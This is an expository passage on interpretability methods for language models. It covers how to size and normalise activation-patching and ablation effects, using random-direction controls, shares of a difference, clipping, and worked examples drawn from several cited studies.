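The vectors had norms of about 15 to 25, so a change of 5 was a fifth to a third of their length. Rotating the vectors did about 43 times as much damage as changing their length when the change was smallest, but only 1.4 times as much when it was largest. The gap for small changes makes sense because LayerNorm cancels the length of its input, so changing the length mostly affects how much later writes to the residual stream count relative to what is already there.

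The order was reversed on a test of subject-verb agreement. When both changes had a norm of 5, changing the length lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while changing the direction lowered it only to 87.9%. The choice of metric can therefore determine which of two interventions of equal size seems stronger.

Matching the norms of two units' writes to the residual stream does not always match the size of the interventions, because a write at right angles to the stream turns it, while a write along the stream mostly changes its length. Matching only the part at right angles, which is 0.5 for a write of norm 1 at 30 degrees to the stream, would give the wrong size for entropy neurons, which work by changing the stream's length.

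The changes also grew at different rates. When both had a norm of 5 at layer 8, the distance from the normal run reached 123.8 by the final layer for turning and 38.9 for changing the length. Vardhan and Teja applied a new change at each of the eight layers, so these distances include the repeated changes as well as amplification. Still, changes that are the same size where they are applied don't stay the same size in later layers.

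Hu and colleagues found a similar difference in Gemma 4 31B under stricter matching. They took corrections from other questions and applied each one at layer 38 in two versions, the original and its mirror image around the line to the target state. Both versions have the same norm and leave the stream equally far from the target. When the corrections came from questions reworded in a different way, the mirror image brought the two runs closer together at layer 45 than the original did in 38 of 48 cases. The mirror images did not produce more right answers, correcting 3 of 96 trials among the failed cases, compared with 5 for the originals.

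### Random changes as a control

Let $g$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the residual stream at some layer, and let $d$ be the number of entries in the stream. A unit's write with norm $s$ and angle $\theta$ to the gradient changes the metric by about $s\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$. For a random direction, the average absolute change is about $0.8\,s\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt d$. Dividing the size of the first by the second gives

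$$\frac{s\,\lVert g\rVert\,|\cos\theta|}{0.8\,s\,\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt d} = 1.25\,\sqrt d\;|\cos\theta|$$

In Gemma 4 31B, where $d$ is 5,376, a write exactly along the gradient therefore has about 92 times the effect of a typical random change. The dose and the gradient's norm both cancel in this ratio, so it shows how closely the unit's write aligns with the gradient, but it can't show that one layer is more sensitive than another. Like dividing by a layer's average score, taking this ratio removes real differences in influence along with artificial ones.

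Subtracting the average signed effect of random changes keeps those differences. This average is zero to first order, because random directions raise the metric as often as they lower it. The second-order term is $s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/(2d)$, where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the metric's second derivatives with respect to each entry of the stream. This term is the harm or benefit to expect from a random change of size $s$.

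Suppose a patch in layer 2 raises the loss by 0.30, and random changes of the same norm raise it by 0.25. A patch in layer 20 raises the loss by 0.20, and random changes of the same norm raise it by 0.02. The layer 2 patch has the larger effect, but subtracting the effect of the random changes leaves 0.05 for layer 2 and 0.18 for layer 20.

You, Jia and colleagues (2026) subtracted random effects in this way in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*. They studied how the prompt's description of the score loss affects whether three small language models consult an expert or answer a question themselves. They copied the residual stream after one layer, at one token, from a run with one description into a run with another. They measured each patch's effect on the log probability of consulting minus that of the most likely answer, then subtracted the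 effect of a random change of equal norm at the same layer and token.

You et al. made 36 comparisons across models, tokens, descriptions and settings. In 18 of them, patches in both directions shifted the metric as predicted, and the shifts were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This supports a causal role for the patched states, but it doesn't rank layers, because the comparisons used only one layer, chosen beforehand, for each of the two tokens.

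The scan used to choose those layers covered eight layers with 128 other questions and measured half the difference between the forward and reverse effects. Halving the difference also cancels the general damage that patching does in both directions. For example, if the true effects are +1 forward and −1 in reverse, and any patch lowers the metric by 0.3, the measured effects are 0.7 and −1.3, and half their difference is still 1.

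A small effect can also come from the architecture alone. In Gemma-4-E4B, one of the three models, the last 18 of the 42 layers get information about other tokens from values that earlier layers computed. From layer 23 onward, no later computation uses the states of tokens before the last one, so patching those states has no effect at any dose.

General damage varies a lot between settings. In Qwen3-32B, random changes at layer 54 with the same norm as the halfway correction raised the margin by 0.013 on average, compared with 2.153 for the correction. In Gemma 4 31B, Hu and colleagues found that random changes of equal norm at layer 38 severely disrupted answers that had been correct. The two tests used different models, layers and cases, so they don't isolate the effect of depth, but they do show why each layer needs its own control.

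Outperforming a random change is also an easy test to pass, since real activations don't point in random directions. Hu and colleagues used a stricter control on the attention output at layer 54. They compared each question's own correction with changes of equal norm taken from other questions whose right answer had the same letter. The question's own correction fixed 16 of 37 failures (43%). The changes from other questions succeeded in 10 of 148 attempts (7%), and random changes in none of 148. A patch can therefore outperform random directions partly because it carries some ordinary signal from the network.

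### The share of a difference between two runs

Instead of controlling the dose, researchers often divide a patch's effect by the whole difference between the two runs. If $M_0$ is the metric in the run that receives the patch, $M_1$ its value in the run that supplies the patch, and $M_p$ its value after patching, the normalised indirect effect is

$$\frac{M_p - M_0}{M_1 - M_0}$$

On any one input, the denominator is the same for every layer, so dividing by it can't change the order of the layers, though it can change the order of their averages over several inputs.

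| | Whole difference | Effect in layer 2 | Effect in layer 20 | Share, layer 2 | Share, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Average | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Layer 20 has the larger average effect, but layer 2 has the larger average share. The average effect gives more weight to inputs on which the runs differ a lot, while the average share weights all inputs equally. Dividing the average effect by the average difference gives 0.44 for layer 2 and 0.47 for layer 20, so layer 20 still ranks higher by this measure.

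Yan and colleagues averaged shares because their hints changed some outputs much more than others, and a few inputs would otherwise have dominated the ranking of layers. However, shares are noisy when the whole difference is small. A measurement error of 0.1 changes the share by 0.01 if the whole difference is 10, but by 1 if it is 0.1. The researchers therefore left out the 40% of inputs on which the hints changed the output least. This makes the ranking more stable, but it then describes only the remaining inputs, and other layers could matter more for those left out.

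A small denominator is also a problem when a study divides only once, after averaging. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) investigated how further training affects a model differently on texts it has already learned from than on new ones. They patched each layer's residual stream from the retrained model into the original model and vice versa, and divided both results by the full effect of the retraining. A positive difference between the two ratios means the effect is already present at that layer. At layer 20, the interval for this difference was 0.31 to 0.93 on one set of math problems, but −3.04 to 0.59 on another, where the denominator was close to zero. At layer 8, the interval on the second set was much narrower, −1.41 to −0.48, despite the same denominator. The numerator at layer 8 was probably almost the full effect with its sign reversed, so errors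 in the numerator and denominator mostly cancelled.

### What clipping hides

Researchers sometimes clip shares, replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Suppose layer 2 has shares of 0.9 and −0.9 on two inputs, while layer 20 has 0.3 on both. The averages are 0 and 0.3, so layer 20 ranks higher. After clipping, the averages are 0.45 and 0.3, so layer 2 ranks higher, even though patching it hurts on one input as much as it helps on the other.

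Clipping also makes noise look like importance. If a layer's shares are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.95, their average after clipping is about 0.3. In a ranking, such a layer would tie with one that reliably accounts for 30% of the difference.

A share above 1 can be valid. Suppose unit A adds 5 to the margin in one run and unit B subtracts 2, while both contribute nothing in the other run, so the margins differ by 3. Patching only A from the first run into the second raises the margin by 5, or 167% of the difference. Clipping this to 100% would hide B's opposing effect.

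Yan and colleagues clip their shares, but their formula can't produce values above 1 in the first place. They measure how far apart two output distributions are by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. If $D$ is the divergence between the runs with and without hints, and $D_p$ is the divergence between the patched run and the run with hints, the share is

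$$1 - \frac{D_p}{D + 0.005}$$

Since $D_p$ is never negative, the share is at most 1. A patch that overshoots moves the output away from the target again, which raises $D_p$ and lowers the share, so overshooting looks the same as falling short. The constant 0.005 prevents division by numbers near zero, but it also gives a positive share to patches that do nothing. For such a patch, $D_p$ equals $D$, so the share is about 0.05 if $D$ is 0.1 and 0.5 if $D$ is 0.005.

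### Patching the whole residual stream

Replacing the whole residual stream at every token gives a share of exactly 1 in every layer of an ordinary transformer. Everything after the patch depends only on the stream, so the patched run becomes identical to the run that supplied the patch. The test would give the same result for a layer that does nothing, so it can't rank layers.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports near-full recovery at every layer of one model, StableLM-2 1.6B, but attributes it to a fault in the code. The experiment ran the same question first with a right answer appended and then with a wrong one, and patched the stream from the first run into the second. The average share recovered was about 1 throughout and 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín found that the code had taken the replacement states from the wrong layers, so they contained nearly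 final information wherever they were inserted. The paper therefore excluded the model from its conclusions. The averages above 1 helped expose the fault, and clipping would have hidden them.

Marín also argues that a valid patch at the first layer couldn't recover the answer, but this doesn't follow from the experiment as described. If the two runs differ only in the final token, all earlier tokens have identical states in both runs, because those states don't depend on later tokens. Replacing the final token's state at any layer, including the first, should then reproduce the other run and give a share of exactly 1. On this reading, the averages near 0 in LLaMA-2 13B are as puzzling as the 1.38 in StableLM, and they are weak evidence that no single layer is responsible. However, the paper's sample answers are whole sentences, so the runs may have differed in more than one token.

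Researchers more commonly patch the stream only at the last token of a prompt, as Yan and colleagues did. If both prompts end with the same token, the share is 0 before the first layer. It is 1 after the last layer, because the next-token probabilities depend only on the last token's final state. In between, it measures how much of the difference has reached the last token. If the share is 0.1 after layer 10, 0.6 after layer 20 and 0.7 after layer 30, layer 30 ranks highest even though most of the information arrived between layers 10 and 20. Ranking layers by this share therefore tends to favor late ones. Patching only what each layer adds to the stream avoids this accumulation.

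Even fairly late in the network, the last token's state doesn't carry the whole effect of rewording the prompt. On a second set of questions, Hu and colleagues copied that state at layer 54 from the reworded run into the original one. This changed the margin by 0.90 on average, ignoring the sign, while rewording the whole prompt changed it by 1.15. The ratio, 79%, overstates how closely the patch matches rewording. The two effects on the same question differed by 0.39 on average, a third of the effect of rewording, because the patch changed the margin too much on some questions and too little on others.

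### Dividing by the effect of a whole layer

The denominator can also differ between layers, as when the effect of ablating a unit is divided by the effect of ablating its whole layer. Suppose ablating unit A in layer 2 raises the loss by 0.02, and ablating all of layer 2 raises it by 2. Ablating unit B in layer 20 raises the loss by 0.01, and ablating all of layer 20 raises it by 0.1. A's effect is then 1% of its layer's effect and B's is 10%, so B ranks higher even though ablating A raises the loss twice as much.

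Dividing a unit's effect by its layer's effect gives the share of the layer's effect that the unit accounts for. These shares help show whether a layer relies on a few units or many. They can't show which of two units in different layers matters more, because the division removes the difference between the layers' effects. To compare A and B, we would have to multiply each share by its layer's effect, which restores the original values of 0.02 and 0.01.

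In a plain chain of layers, dividing by the whole-layer effect doesn't change how units in different layers compare if we ablate units by setting them to their values on a fixed reference input, because every layer then has the same whole-layer effect. In residual networks, whole-layer effects can differ widely between layers.

Like other signed scores, these shares are hard to interpret when units have opposite effects. If ablating one unit raises the loss by 0.03, ablating another lowers it by 0.02, and ablating the whole layer lowers it by 0.01, the first unit has a share of −300% even though it is helpful. Reporting the whole-layer effect next to the shares lets readers spot such cases and recover the original effects.
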